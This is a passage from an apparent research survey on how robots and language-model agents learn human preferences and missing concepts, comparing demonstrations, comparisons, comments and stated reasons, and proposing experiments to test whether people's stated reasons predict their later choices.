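*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models sway people's judgements of what is plausible. So when a person accepts a preference that a system has inferred, as in the experiments with editable dimensions, the suggestion itself may have persuaded them.

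Reading behaviour is a partial check on the reasons people give. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated how long annotators looked at each word while they compared answers. If someone blames an answer's last sentence but never read that far, their reason is doubtful. A long look at a word is weaker evidence that it affected their choice, because people also linger over words that are merely odd.

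### Grips, gaits and unusual preferences

Some concepts are hard to describe even for people who know exactly what they want. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, sport and medical procedures still rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. A user who can't describe a comfortable grip may be able to guide the robot's fingers into it, and a supervisor who can't say why a reply sounds cold may be able to rewrite it.

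Some people can't demonstrate the concept either. Someone who needs a powered exoskeleton to walk may be unable to show it the gait they would like. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes learning users' gait preferences from ratings and comparisons, which is an advantage of feedback without words. But a machine can find the gait a user likes best without learning what makes it comfortable, so it might have to start learning again on stairs.

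Unusual preferences cause a different problem, because the listener may infer the wrong reason even when the person has the right words. Suppose a user says "Keep that away from my laptop" because they dislike anything moving across the screen. A language model will infer that they are worried about spilled coffee. If it assigns that explanation a probability of 95% and the real one 5%, the sentence won't shift those probabilities, because both explanations fit it equally well.

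Suppose the user also objects when the arm carries an empty cup along the same route, and that someone worried about spills would object 5% of the time, while someone who wants a clear view of the screen would object 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the screen explanation from 5% to 49%, and a second independent objection raises it to 94%. The agent could get the same evidence faster by asking about an empty cup, but only if its language model includes the screen among the possible explanations.

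Asking also helps when people leave out something that seems obvious to them. Peng and colleagues mention a user who thinks of a glass mug as a cup. The request "Get my mug" doesn't reveal this, but the user could easily say whether the material matters if asked.

### What each kind of feedback costs

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists expressiveness and cognitive ease as separate qualities of feedback. Feedback that is easy to give may convey very little.

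Bıyık notes that people often find it easier to choose between two motions than to guide a robot through one, but that the robot then needs many more rounds. Choosing the most informative questions made learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. Learning from comments took almost half as much time as learning from comparisons, partly because the user watches one motion instead of two. At 16 seconds per motion, about the length of a demonstration in Merker and colleagues' study, ten comments require 160 seconds of watching and ten comparisons require 320. Users also choose which aspect of the motion to comment on, which reveals something about what they care about.

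In the 2023 game, when the rule was moderately complex, people who taught by demonstration found the task easy, but their learners found it hard. When people taught with words, both teacher and learner found it easy as long as they could see the same features. A robot's user might therefore think a demonstration went well when the robot understood little.

These comparisons leave out corrections and interventions. A push takes only a moment, but someone has to watch the robot until a push is needed. The existing figures also measure the effort of teaching a reward, but the relevant measure for a concept gap is the time until the robot can use the missing concept.

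### Checking a reason against later choices

To find out how much to trust stated reasons, researchers could ask supervisors to compare replies to customer complaints and explain their choices without a list of attributes to choose from. In some pairs, only one reply would blame the customer, which is a noticeable and plausible reason to prefer the other. The researchers would also vary which reply appears on the right, which Nisbett and Wilson would expect to influence people without their noticing.

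The supervisors would then judge new pairs in which an editor had changed only one property, such as blame, length or formality. If someone says they dislike blame, they should prefer the version without it. Half of the supervisors would judge these pairs before giving their reasons, since stating a reason might influence later choices. Everyone would judge some pairs again a few days later to show how predictable their choices could be at most.

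Observers, including other people and a language model, would see each supervisor's original choices without the reasons and write their own explanations. If the supervisors' reasons predicted 70% of 400 later choices and the observers' explanations predicted 60% of another 400, the difference would be about three standard errors, treating the choices as independent. That would show that people can tell an agent something it couldn't have worked out from their choices. If the observers' explanations predicted equally well, asking for reasons would add little to studying the choices.

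A more practical test would have users watch a robot arm that can't compute its distance from a person's body, then say without hints what bothered them. Researchers would teach the arm either the concept the user named or one an observer guessed, using the same amount of training data. The user would then watch again without being told which concept had been added. If complaints stopped more often when the arm was taught the user's concept, an agent would have good reason to act on what people say. If they didn't, it should treat each complaint as a guess and check it with a contrasting example before changing its reward.
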